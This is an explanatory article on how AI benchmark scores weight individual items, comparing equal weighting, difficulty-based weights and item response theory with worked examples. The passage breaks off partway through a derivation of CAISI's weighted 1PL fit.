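# Weighting test items by difficulty when scoring AI capabilities

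## What a benchmark score adds up

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare what AI models can do. Some benchmarks resemble school exams, such as MMLU-Pro, which has 12,257 multiple-choice questions from 14 subject areas. Others are closer to real work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problem reports from software projects, and the model has to change the code to fix each problem. Most readers see a single score for each model, which depends on how much each question counts. Most benchmarks count every question the same, even though some are far harder than others. Researchers in educational testing have long disagreed about whether this is right, and AI researchers now disagree about it too.

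### From answers to a score

An item is one question or task that a grader scores separately. When several models attempt the same items, the results form a table called the response matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each item. Each cell records how that model did on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the matrix's dimensions for dozens of benchmarks, including 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro and 134 models by 500 items for SWE-bench Verified.

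In the simplest case, a cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But a grader may give partial credit, or the testers may run each item many times and enter the fraction of successes. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 30 mathematics questions from each of four competitions and ran each question 80 times per model, so a cell in their data can take any of 81 values. Cells can also be empty. The matrix for LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, is only 88.8% full because older models were tested on earlier, smaller versions. On SWE-bench, a row stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies tools and handles errors. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that some of what looks like the model's ability may come from the scaffold.

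A leaderboard reduces each model's results to one number. The standard method, which *Position* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes and then criticises, is to score correct answers 1 and incorrect answers 0 and take the average. The result is raw accuracy, the share of items that the model gets right. Many benchmarks report the total instead, but *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) notes that dividing the total by the number of items gives the average, so the two always rank models in the same order.

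Raw accuracy is one case of something more general. Write $y_j$ for a model's result on item $j$, and $w_j$ for the weight of that item, meaning the share of the total score that rides on it. Then the score on a benchmark of $n$ items is

$$S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, y_j, \qquad \text{with } w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n = 1.$$

Setting every weight to $1/n$ gives raw accuracy. It follows that no score of this kind is free of weights, including the ones that people call unweighted. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a test of code security, makes this explicit by publishing two scores side by side. In one, the weights reflect how severe each security flaw is and how much each test scenario matters. In the other, all the weights equal 1.0. (Severity is a different thing from difficulty, of course. A flaw can be disastrous and easy to avoid.)

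### Ten items and two models

The simplest measure of difficulty for weighting items is the solve rate, the share of a calibration pool that gets an item right. The calibration pool is the set of models, or people, whose results are used to estimate how hard the items are. If the pool has 20 models and two of them solve an item, its solve rate is 0.1. School testers have long used the same quantity. In *Sample-free Test Calibration and Person Measurement*, the psychometrician Benjamin Wright describes it as the traditional definition of an item's easiness and complains that it depends heavily on who happens to be in the sample.

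That complaint also applies to AI. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark on which language models hunt for software bugs, sorts its 77 challenges into five tiers of difficulty using the results of just three models. Its developers acknowledge that a challenge's difficulty is therefore relative to those three models, and that the method is circular because the models' results determine the coefficients used to score them.

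Now take an invented benchmark with ten items, and two models that attempt it.

| Items | Solve rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.9 | solves all five | solves all five |
| 6 | 0.9 | solves it | fails it |
| 7 and 8 | 0.5 | solves both | fails both |
| 9 and 10 | 0.1 | fails both | solves both |
| **Raw accuracy** | | **80%** | **70%** |

The average member of the calibration pool would score 66%, the mean of the ten solve rates, so both models are above average. Which model is more capable?

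A's raw accuracy is ten points higher than B's. A solves every item up to a certain level of difficulty and none above it. B solves two items that nine out of ten models fail, but fails one that nine out of ten models solve. The table is consistent with several explanations. B may have a real strength that A lacks, it may have been lucky, it may have seen items 9 and 10 in its training data, or a faulty answer key may have marked its correct answer to item 6 wrong.

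It does show exactly where the disagreement lies. Both models solve items 1 to 5, so those items cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$S_A - S_B = (w_6 + w_7 + w_8) - (w_9 + w_{10}).$$

With equal weights, A's lead is 3/10 minus 2/10, or 1/10. A stays ahead as long as items 6, 7 and 8 together weigh more than items 9 and 10 together, and B overtakes it once they weigh less. The five items that both models solve add the same amount to each score, so they don't affect which model ranks higher.

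Weights can reverse a ranking only when each model solves something that the other fails. If A had solved everything that B solved and more, no set of positive weights could have put B ahead. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) call this dominance in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. They show that it holds between any two systems of different ability if each solves every item up to some difficulty and none beyond it. They also say that a system that did well on hard items but poorly on easy ones would be "a strange specimen".

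B is a mild example of that sort, and real models resemble it fairly often. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the items of 25 benchmarks by overall solve rate, then counted, for each model, the pairs in which the model did worse on the easier item. These reversals made up between 6% and 29% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. For B, 6 of the 28 pairs whose solve rates differ are reversals, or 21%. Some of the reversals in the real data must be luck, since each model had only four or eight attempts per item on most of the benchmarks, but a scoring rule still has to handle rows like B's.

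### Where the weights come in

Benchmark developers can assign a weight to each item. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on maintaining computing infrastructure, breaks most of its tasks into separate checks and gives each check a weight of $(1 - p) + 0.1$, where $p$ is the share of recorded attempts that passed it. Weights therefore range from 0.1 for a check that every attempt passed to 1.1 for one that none passed. An agent that passes seven of eight checks would score 0.875 with equal weights, but could score about 0.53 with these weights if it misses the hardest check.

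A benchmark's scoring rule can also weight tasks without anyone setting the weights explicitly. SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks in which a model tries to make software run faster, and it combines the speedups with a harmonic mean, which is the number of tasks divided by the sum of the reciprocals of the speedups. A speedup close to zero therefore adds a very large term to that sum. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the ten worst tasks in each submission accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, and that a single task accounted for a third of it for Claude Opus 4.5. This rule does not fit the formula above, because a task's influence depends on how badly the particular model did on it, so two models on the same leaderboard are in effect scored with different weights.

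Combining several benchmarks into one index also involves weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. Two of them, HLE-Diamond and the science benchmark CritPt, each make up 10% of the index. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and the CritPt set has 40, so one CritPt question is worth 0.25 percentage points of the index and one HLE-Diamond question is worth 0.01. The CritPt question therefore counts 25 times as much, although nobody compared the two questions with each other.

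Arbitrary choices about how to group items into benchmarks can matter just as much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method for placing many benchmarks on a common scale using only each model's average score on each benchmark. The paper acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would double its weight. Pooling all the items avoids that problem, but the largest benchmark then dominates. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test of software that extracts content from documents, addresses this by averaging within each group of pages and then combining the group averages with fixed weights. Adding pages to a group no longer increases its weight, though someone still has to choose the weights.

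Weighting is least visible in the choice of which items to include. An item that nobody wrote, or that the developers left out, has a weight of zero. The Intelligence Index, for example, uses a hard subset of 40 of CritPt's 70 questions, so the other 30 count for nothing in the index. Sun and colleagues formalize the general point by placing an equal mass at each item's level of difficulty. Raw accuracy therefore weights difficulty levels by the proportions of easy and hard items that the developers happened to include.

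Data from a human exam give an idea of the size of the effect. Wright took the answers of 976 beginning law students to 48 reading-comprehension items and split the items into the 24 easiest and the 24 hardest. The same students averaged 17.16 out of 24 (72%) on the easy half and 10.38 (43%) on the hard half. The choice of items changes only the level of the scores there, but in the ten-item example it can also change their order. If the test had two more items like 9 and 10, which B solves and A does not, A would go from 8 out of 10 to 8 out of 12 (67%), and B from 7 out of 10 to 9 out of 12 (75%), with every item still counting equally.

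### Where the question came from

Clauser, Clauser and Clauser (2025), in *The History of Educational Measurement*, trace the testing of candidates for government posts in China back more than 3,000 years, and the use of tests to judge a whole school system to Horace Mann's work in Boston in the first half of the nineteenth century. A theory of what the marks mean came much later. Wright recalled being puzzled at school that a mark of 100% could mean either that the pupil was clever or that the test was easy. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, showed that the relation between a person's score and ability depends on how difficult the items are and how strongly they correlate with one another. Work of this kind led to item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models in which the chance of success on an item depends on the test-taker's ability and on properties of the item.

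Machine learning researchers were averaging scores long before they used item response theory (IRT). Sun and colleagues credit John Lalor, Hao Wu and Hong Yu with introducing IRT to the evaluation of language-processing systems in 2016. In 2018, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo were early to raise the question of difficulty for AI benchmarks in general, using results from Atari games and a video-game competition. They wrote the score as an average weighted by each problem's importance. They argued that harder problems should not count for more just because they are harder, but that any measure of a system's quality, and especially any measure of progress, should take difficulty into account. In their data, IRT ability estimates ranked the game-playing systems in almost the same order as average scores did.

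People who build and study benchmarks defend four approaches, which can lead to different conclusions about A and B. One is to count every item equally and report raw accuracy, which Hariri and colleagues use as their reference ranking partly because it is easy to interpret and widely used. Zhuang and colleagues prefer to estimate each model's underlying ability with IRT, because items differ in difficulty, in quality and in how easily a model can guess the answer. *InfraBench* gives harder items more credit, because an item that nearly every model passes does little to tell models apart. Sun and colleagues recommend that evaluators who know the purpose of their evaluation decide in advance which levels of difficulty matter for it and choose a mix of items to match.

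## The case for counting every item equally

Anyone who has the list of items that a model got right can find its raw accuracy by counting, without fitting a statistical model or choosing a calibration pool. Readers can also interpret the score by itself, because a model that scores 70% solved seven in ten of these items.

A model's raw accuracy also stays the same when other models join the leaderboard, whereas a score that depends on solve rates can change. Suppose the calibration pool in the ten-item example has 20 models, and scoring uses inverse solve-rate weighting, which makes each item's weight proportional to one divided by its solve rate. Items 1 to 6 then weigh 1.1 each, items 7 and 8 weigh 2 each, and items 9 and 10 weigh 10 each. B leads A by 83% to 35%. If 20 newer models that solve every item then join the pool, the solve rates rise to 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, and the weight of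 items 9 and 10 drops from 10 to 1.8 each. A now leads B by 71.2% to 70.5%, although neither model's answers have changed.

Freezing the pool of models would prevent this, but the weights would then reflect what was hard for the first 20 models. With equal weights, the developer can't choose weights after seeing which models they favour, though the developer still chooses the items. Equal weights are no more transparent than a published list of fixed weights, which also lets outsiders recompute the score.

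### What unequal weights cost

Unequal weights usually make a score noisier. The items in a benchmark are a sample of those that its developers might have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different result. If a model has the same chance $p$ of solving each of $n$ independent items, the standard error of its accuracy, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

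Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates a standard error of 4 percentage points for a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 programming questions. On a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the standard error would be 9 points.

With unequal weights, a few heavy items contribute most of the noise. If each item's result has variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_j^2 / (\sum w_j)^2$, whereas a plain average of $m$ items has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of items:

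$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_j\right)^2}{\sum w_j^2}.$$

This equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise. In the ten-item example, with the original pool of 20 models, the inverse solve-rate weights add up to 30.7 and their squares to 215.4, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 4.4. For a model with a 50% chance of solving each item, weighting raises the standard error from 16 points to 24. The formula assumes that all items are equally noisy, but they are not. If a model's chance of solving each item were equal to the item's solve rate, weighting would raise the standard error from 11 points to 15, the same increase as cutting the test from ten items to between five and six.

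The same arithmetic applies to an index of several benchmarks. In the Intelligence Index, one CritPt question counts as much as 25 HLE-Diamond questions, so the 1,040 questions in the two sets give a score as precise as one from about 154 equally weighted questions.

Unequal weights would still be worth using if they widened the real gaps between models by more than they increased the noise, or if the weighted score measured something more important.

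### When weights hardly matter

Test theorists have known since the 1930s that reweighting a long test often changes very little. Wilks (1938) proved in *Weighting systems for linear functions of correlated variables* that when many variables are positively correlated, almost any two weighted totals agree closely. Gulliksen (1950) gave a more general version in *Theory of Mental Tests*, according to McClelland (1978), whose *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions* is mostly a reply to this line of work.

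A simplified case shows the mechanism. Suppose that the results on all $n$ items vary equally from model to model, and that every pair of items has the same correlation $r$. The correlation between the weighted total and the plain total is then

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{r + (1-r)/n}{r + (1-r)/n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

The standalone $r$ represents what the items have in common, which contributes to the total under either weighting. The other terms represent what is specific to each item, and they shrink as the test gets longer. With $r = 0.2$ and the weights from the ten-item example, the two totals correlate at 0.85. On a 500-item test with the same proportions of easy, medium and hard items, they correlate at 0.995. If the items had nothing in common ($r = 0$), the correlation would be 0.66 on either test, so a longer test brings the two totals closer together only when the items correlate.

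Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, studied the related problem of predicting an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several measurements. He assumed that the $k$ measurements are uncorrelated and that the best weight for each could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. He calculated that the expected loss from using 0.5 for all of them is less than $k/96$ of the outcome's variance. He forgot to divide his integral by the width of the interval, and the correct figure is $k/48$, which is still modest at about 4% with two measurements.

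His other argument probably matters more for AI. Weights fitted to data also fit the noise in that data, so they lose some of their apparent accuracy on a new sample. Equal weights avoid this loss because they aren't fitted. In one example from Dawes (1979), *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, researchers predicted the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten variables. Predictions made with equal weights correlated at 0.60 with the actual grades, compared with 0.57 for regression weights on new data and an average of 0.51 for random weights with the correct signs. Regression did beat equal weights at distinguishing neurotic from psychotic patients, by 0.46 to 0.34, but there it had data from 861 patients to fit 11 weights.

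Dawes says fitted weights need 15 or 20 observations per predictor to do better than equal ones. AI benchmarks have far fewer. The response matrix for MMLU-Pro covers 48 models and has about 255 times as many items as models. This is a strong argument against fitting a separate, unconstrained weight for each item. It is a weaker argument against inverse solve-rate weighting, which doesn't fit weights to an outcome, although a solve rate from 48 models is still a rough estimate.

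### Whether AI benchmarks meet the conditions

Hariri and colleagues ran the most direct test, ranking their 20 models by 72 methods on each of the four mathematics competitions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models alike and −1 when they disagree on every pair. The other methods had a mean tau of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by average accuracy, depending on the competition, or roughly five to seven reversals among the 190 pairs of models. Between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly.

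The largest disagreements, however, came from a few voting rules and from rules that weight questions by difficulty. On each competition, the method that disagreed most had a tau between 0.68 and 0.79, or some 20 to 30 reversed pairs of models. Each competition has only 30 questions, and weights have more influence on short tests. Chance in a single run also reordered the models more than most changes of rule did. When the researchers kept only one of the 80 attempts at each question, even the best method for each competition had a tau of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the full accuracy ranking.

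Benchmarks only partly meet the condition that their items correlate positively with each other. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports how success on each of 567 items from the multiple-choice test MMLU correlates with the score on all the others, across 66 models. The correlation was 0.84 for one item but close to zero or negative for some others, meaning that stronger models did no better on those items or did worse. MMLU-Pro, the harder successor, had a smaller proportion of such items, but some remained even after expert review.

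Counting an item of that kind equally gives credit for something unrelated to the rest of the test, or opposed to it. Some of these items may be broken, with a wrong answer key, wording or grader, while others may measure a skill that the rest of the test neglects. The classical defence of equal weights, including Wainer's, applies to a test from which poor items have already been removed. Wainer quotes a colleague's remark that test makers have thrown out poor items before summing the others since the Army Alpha, an American test from the First World War.

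The classical results also don't settle which model comes first on a leaderboard. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) concludes from Wilks's theorem that people who pick candidates from the top of a list can ignore the weights, because the order remains almost constant. When ranking AI models, the small changes that remain can matter. Even if scores under two weightings correlate at 0.995, a model's score under one typically differs from the value predicted by the other by a tenth of the standard deviation across models. If accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, that difference is 1.5 points, enough to swap two leaders that are a point apart.

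McClelland's deeper objection was that the theorems assume good qualities correlate positively, but in difficult choices they correlate negatively. A choice is difficult only when no option is best on everything, and then options with more of one good quality usually have less of another. In one of his cases, two qualities correlate at −0.93 and their proper weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so a total with equal weights captures only 12.4% of the variance in the correct evaluations. Dawes had praised a study in which equal weights helped the Denver police choose a bullet that all parties accepted, but McClelland pointed out that stopping power and low risk of injury correlated at −0.98 in that study.

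Something similar happens at the top of a leaderboard. If several models have nearly the same accuracy, one that does better on the easy half of the test must do worse on the hard half. Scores on the two halves can therefore be positively correlated across all models but negatively correlated among the leaders, whose order then depends on the weights. McClelland's argument establishes that the choice of weights matters in this case, but not that harder items deserve more weight.

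A defender of equal weights can reply that such close leaders are often effectively tied. *evalci* (2026) calculates that a gap of two points on a few thousand items is frequently within the noise. Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends that developers report standard errors and compare two models question by question. Pairing the results this way removes luck that both models share, such as an unusually easy set of questions, and Wang finds that it can detect differences several times smaller. Pairing doesn't help in the ten-item example, where each model tends to solve what the other misses and A's ten-point lead has a paired standard error of 22 points.

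### Three limits of raw accuracy

Once models solve nearly every item, a large advance in capability can raise raw accuracy by only a point or two. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* finds that a substantial share of MMLU-Pro's items are now very easy for the 72 models it examines, all from after June 2024. Defenders of equal weighting would retire the test and write a harder one, because weights cannot supply information that the items lack. If every model solves the same 950 of 1,000 items, and two models solve 10 and 20 of the other 50, moving all the weight to those 50 widens the gap from 1 point to 20. But it increases the standard error almost as much, because the same 50 items still provide all the evidence of a difference between the two models.

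Retiring a test once it stops distinguishing between models works better in principle than in practice. By 2023 the toxicity test RealToxicityPrompts no longer distinguished between several versions of GPT, but researchers kept using it widely beyond 2024. Replacing a test also interrupts the record of scores over time, since 60% on the new test has no obvious relation to 95% on the old one.

Another objection to raw accuracy is that the ranking depends on the mix of easy and hard items, which may reflect only which items were convenient to collect. The best reply is to publish the results for every item. Equal weighting is then a default, and readers who dislike the mix can apply their own weights, which they couldn't do from an average alone.

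*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses by 444 models to over 160,000 items. The archive stores each item's content, the input the model received, its response and the score. In one analysis, the researchers studied a task from the bAbI collection that tests simple deduction with questions such as what a particular wolf is afraid of. They grouped the items by how models performed on them, and the groups largely followed the correct answer. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with "wolf" fell into another. Success depended partly on which animal a model was inclined to name. An average score can hide this problem, and no weighting by difficulty would have corrected it.

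One objection to releasing item-level data is that developers may train on published items. The paper proposes holding some items back, checking who gets access, or delaying release, and it argues that developers can more easily filter test items out of their training data when those items are known. Another objection is that preparing the data takes work, but evaluators have already generated the responses, so most of the work is converting and checking files. Delayed release seems a reasonable compromise for ordinary benchmarks, although outsiders cannot check a score when it first appears and attracts the most attention.

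Raw accuracy is hardest to defend when the models being compared took different tests. If A had attempted only items 1 to 8, it would have scored 100%, and B's 70% on all ten would look far worse than it is. A defender can insist on running every model on every item, but that is impossible when a company has withdrawn an old model, and expensive when each item is a long task. The defender can instead compare models only on the items they share, but that would discard items 9 and 10, the only ones on which B does better. When every model has taken the same items, the simplest form of item response theory ranks them exactly as raw accuracy does, but the two rankings can differ when results are missing.

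## The case for estimating ability with item response theory

Item response theory treats a model's answers as evidence about an ability that cannot be observed directly. The score is an estimate of that ability, the value that makes the model's successes and failures most probable. Although the calculation uses each item's difficulty, the simplest version of the theory gives no extra credit for solving hard items. In more elaborate versions, the credit depends on other properties of the item.

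### Difficulty alone

The one-parameter version, 1PL, gives each item a single property, its difficulty $b_j$. A model of ability $\theta$ solves item $j$ with probability

$$P_j = \sigma(\theta - b_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b_j)}}.$$

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher and 27% when it is one unit lower. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every item (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by $e$, or about 2.7.

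Suppose that, for a model of given ability, the results on different items are independent. The probability of its whole row in the response matrix is then a product with one factor per item, and the logarithm of that product, the log-likelihood, is a sum:

$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_j \big[\, y_j \log P_j + (1 - y_j)\log(1 - P_j) \,\big].$$

Here $y_j$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Substituting the 1PL formula and collecting terms gives

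$$\ell(\theta) = \theta R - \sum_j y_j b_j - \sum_j \log\!\left(1 + e^{\theta - b_j}\right), \qquad R = \sum_j y_j.$$

$R$ is simply the number of correct answers. Which items the model solved matters only in the middle term, and that term does not contain $\theta$. It makes the row more or less surprising, so it raises or lowers the whole curve, but it cannot move the peak. At the peak the slope is zero, which means that

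$$R = \sum_j P_j(\theta).$$

The estimated ability is therefore the one at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. The expected number rises with $\theta$, so if every model attempted every item, a model with more correct answers gets a higher estimate, and 1PL ranks the models exactly as raw accuracy does.

For the ten-item example, let the difficulties be −2.2 for items 1 to 6, 0 for items 7 and 8, and 2.2 for items 9 and 10. A model with ability 0 then has 90%, 50% and 10% chances of solving an item in the three groups, matching the solve rates. A's eight correct answers give it an ability of 1.33, and B's seven give it 0.34, so A's odds of solving any item are about 2.7 times B's.

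Under 1PL, B gets no extra credit for items 9 and 10. When two models have the same total, the one with more successes on hard items also has more failures on easy ones. Its unexpected failures are evidence of lower ability, and they exactly cancel the evidence of higher ability from its successes on hard items.

### Discrimination and guessing

1PL leaves out the differences in quality and ease of guessing that Zhuang and colleagues point to. The two-parameter version, 2PL, deals with quality by giving each item a discrimination $a_j$, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty:

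$$P_j = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big).$$

With a discrimination of 1, moving from one unit below the difficulty to one unit above it raises the chance of success from 27% to 73%. With a discrimination of 3, the same move raises it from 5% to 95%. Repeating the earlier steps puts $\sum a_j y_j$ in the place of $R$, and the condition at the peak becomes

$$\sum_j a_j y_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta).$$

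Each correct answer is now weighted by its item's discrimination, and difficulty again has no effect on the weights. If items 1 to 8 have a discrimination of 1 and items 9 and 10 have one of $a$, A's total is 8 and B's is $5 + 2a$, so B overtakes A only when $a$ exceeds 1.5. If the hard items discriminate less well than the others, B falls further behind.

Provided that 2PL describes the data, discrimination is the weight that best balances wider gaps between models against the extra noise of unequal weighting. To detect a small difference in ability, an item should count in proportion to how fast its chance of success rises with ability, divided by the variance of its result:

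$$w_j = \frac{P_j'(\theta)}{P_j(1 - P_j)}.$$

Under 2PL the numerator is $a_jP_j(1-P_j)$, so the ratio is $a_j$. The benefit depends on accurate estimates of the discriminations, which require many more test-takers than counting correct answers does.

2PL also addresses the objection that equal weights give full credit to MMLU items that have almost no correlation with the rest of the test. It gives these items a discrimination near zero, so they have little effect on the ability estimate. However, this reduces the weight of sound items that measure a skill few other items test, as well as the weight of faulty items.

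The three-parameter version, 3PL, adds a guessing parameter $c_j$, which is about 0.25 for a question with four options. Write $K_j$ for the 2PL probability $\sigma(a_j(\theta - b_j))$, and think of it as the chance that the model knows the answer. If it does not know, it guesses correctly with probability $c_j$, so

$$P_j = K_j + (1 - K_j)\,c_j = c_j + (1 - c_j)K_j.$$

The weight follows from the same ratio as before. The rise in $P_j$ is $a_j(1-c_j)K_j(1-K_j)$ and the chance of failure is $(1-c_j)(1-K_j)$, so most of the factors cancel:

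$$w_j = \frac{a_j K_j}{P_j} = \frac{a_j\,(P_j - c_j)}{(1 - c_j)\,P_j}.$$

By Bayes' rule, $K_j/P_j$ is the probability that a correct answer came from knowledge rather than a guess. For a model of ability 0 and a four-option question with a discrimination of 1, the weight is 0.97 at a difficulty of −2.2, 0.80 at 0, 0.31 at 2.2 and 0.07 at 4. A correct answer to an item far too hard for the model is probably a guess, so it gets almost no weight.

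The weights in 3PL therefore depend on the tested model's ability, so the same correct answer can count more for one model than for another. If the questions in the example above had the same difficulties but four answer options each, Model B's estimated ability would drop to −1.30. At that ability, each correct answer to a hard question has a weight of 0.11, compared with 0.91 for an easy one.

| IRT model | Ability of A | Ability of B |
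|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 1.33 | 0.34 |
| 2PL, discrimination 2 on items 9 and 10 and 1 elsewhere | 1.32 | 1.87 |
| 3PL, discrimination 1 and guessing 0.25 on every item | 1.11 | −1.30 |

The difficulties are the same in all three rows, and A and B gave the same answers. Whether guessing matters depends on the test format. A model can guess the answer to a four-option question, but it can hardly guess a software fix that passes a set of tests. When the guessing parameter $c_j$ is zero, 3PL reduces to 2PL.

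### Gaps in the data

With complete data, 1PL adds little to raw accuracy beyond a different spacing of the scores. It is more useful when models take different items, for example if A attempts only items 1 to 8. No finite ability would then fit A's perfect score best under 1PL, because raising $\theta$ always makes a perfect score more probable. Statisticians usually solve this with a prior, an assumption about which abilities are plausible, made before seeing the results. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, A's estimated ability is 0.86 and B's is 0.18. If A had attempted the last two items and failed them, its estimate would have been 0.66.

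Skipping the two hard items would thus have tripled A's lead in raw accuracy, from 10 points to 30, but raised its lead in estimated ability only from about 0.5 to 0.7. IRT doesn't remove the advantage completely because it treats a skipped item as uninformative about how the model would have done, and here the model would have failed.

The distortion in raw accuracy can be much larger when the gaps depend on item difficulty. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example in which one system has ability 2.0 and takes only items of difficulty 1.0, while another has ability −0.5 and takes only items of difficulty −1.5. Each is one unit above its items, so with a discrimination of 1 both score 73%. On any shared item, the stronger system would have about 12 times the weaker one's odds of success.

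Kang built four simulated test programmes in which the true abilities were known. One imitated the GLUE language benchmark, with 12 models that all took the same eight tasks. The other three imitated drug trials and tests of self-driving cars and security products. In each, weak systems faced only the easier conditions, while strong ones faced mostly the harder ones.

| Simulated programme | Share of cells filled | Range of difficulty | Rank correlation with the truth, simple average | Same, 2PL |
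|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

Among the eight security products, simple averaging moved one that had mostly faced sophisticated attacks from second place to fifth, and another from third to first. Kang then varied the amount of missing data and the range of difficulty over 150 combinations. When whether a system skipped an item depended on the item's difficulty, the rank correlation of simple averages fell as low as 0.24. It never fell below 0.77 when items were missing at random, which suggests that bias in which items are missing does far more harm than missing data itself. The rank correlation of the 2PL estimates stayed at 0.993 or above.

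Those last figures are weak evidence about real benchmarks, because Kang generated all the results from a 2PL model. Each simulated system had a single ability and each item had a fixed difficulty and discrimination, so 2PL only had to recover the numbers that produced the data. Kang acknowledges that the design favours methods of this kind. Kang also simulated at least 100 attempts for every filled cell, whereas many AI benchmarks record only one. The failure of simple averages is a more general result, because it requires only that items differ in difficulty and that systems take different items.

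Kang's chosen parameters also happen to favour hard items. Port scans, the easiest attack, have a discrimination of 1.0, and nation-state attacks, the hardest, have 3.5, so 2PL gives success against a nation-state attack 3.5 times the weight of success against a port scan. If hard items in real benchmarks also discriminated better, 2PL would give them more credit, but because of their discrimination rather than their difficulty.

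### Linking tests and stretching the ceiling

The same reasoning lets IRT place different tests on one scale, which helps when developers replace an easy benchmark with a new one. For simplicity, suppose that all the items within each test are equally difficult and that 1PL holds. One model scored 95% on the old test and 20% on the new one. Its log-odds of a correct answer are 2.94 and −1.39, so the new test is 4.33 units harder. If a newer model scores 60% on the new test, its ability is 0.41 units above that test's difficulty and 4.74 units above the old test's. Its expected score on the old test, which it never took, is therefore 99%.

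A real link between two tests should rest on many shared models, because a single model may have an unusual strength or may have trained on the old questions. The two tests must also measure the same ability. If the old test covered facts and the new one covered long software projects, the arithmetic would still produce a number, but it would mean very little.

The example also shows that IRT changes the gaps between models' scores while keeping the models in the same order. Going from 50% to 60% accuracy raises estimated ability by 0.41 units, while going from 95% to 99% raises it by 1.65, four times as much. This fits the intuition that a model that makes one error in a hundred is well ahead of one that makes five. The size of these gaps matters to anyone measuring the pace of progress.

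Unfortunately, the noise also grows as accuracy approaches 100%. On 1,000 equally difficult items, the standard error of the estimated ability is 0.06 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.15 at 95% and 0.32 at 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor* shows the same effect on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. In its simplified model, a score of 50% fixes an AI model's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within 4 points.

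### CAISI's capability scale

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, uses 1PL on individual tasks. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, CAISI (2026) fitted 1PL to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It chose 1PL because the method is simple and predicted results well. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. The scores were 1260 for GPT-5.5, 999 for Claude Opus 4.6, 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini.

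The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 14 times DeepSeek's. If DeepSeek has a 50% chance on a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time. The odds ratios calculated from whole-benchmark scores are smaller. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 cybersecurity challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek 32%, an odds ratio of 5. On SWE-bench Verified, the ratio is only 1.5. Benchmarks contain many tasks that both models solve or both fail, which brings their scores closer together. The ratio also varies widely between benchmarks, which may mean that a single scale does not describe the two models equally well on all of them.

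In an ordinary 1PL fit every task counts the same, so the largest benchmarks dominate. CAISI instead gave equal weight to each of five domains, and within a domain to each benchmark. The usual way to do this is to multiply each task's term in the log-likelihood by a weight:

$$\ell_w(\theta) = \sum_j w_j\big[\, y_j \log P_j + (1 - y_j)\log(1 - P_j) \,\big], \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{5\,B_j\,n_j},$$

where $B_j$ is the number of benchmarks in the task's domain and $n_j$ is the number of tasks in its benchmark. Setting the slope to zero gives

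$$\sum_j w_j y_j = \sum_j w_j P_j(\theta).$$

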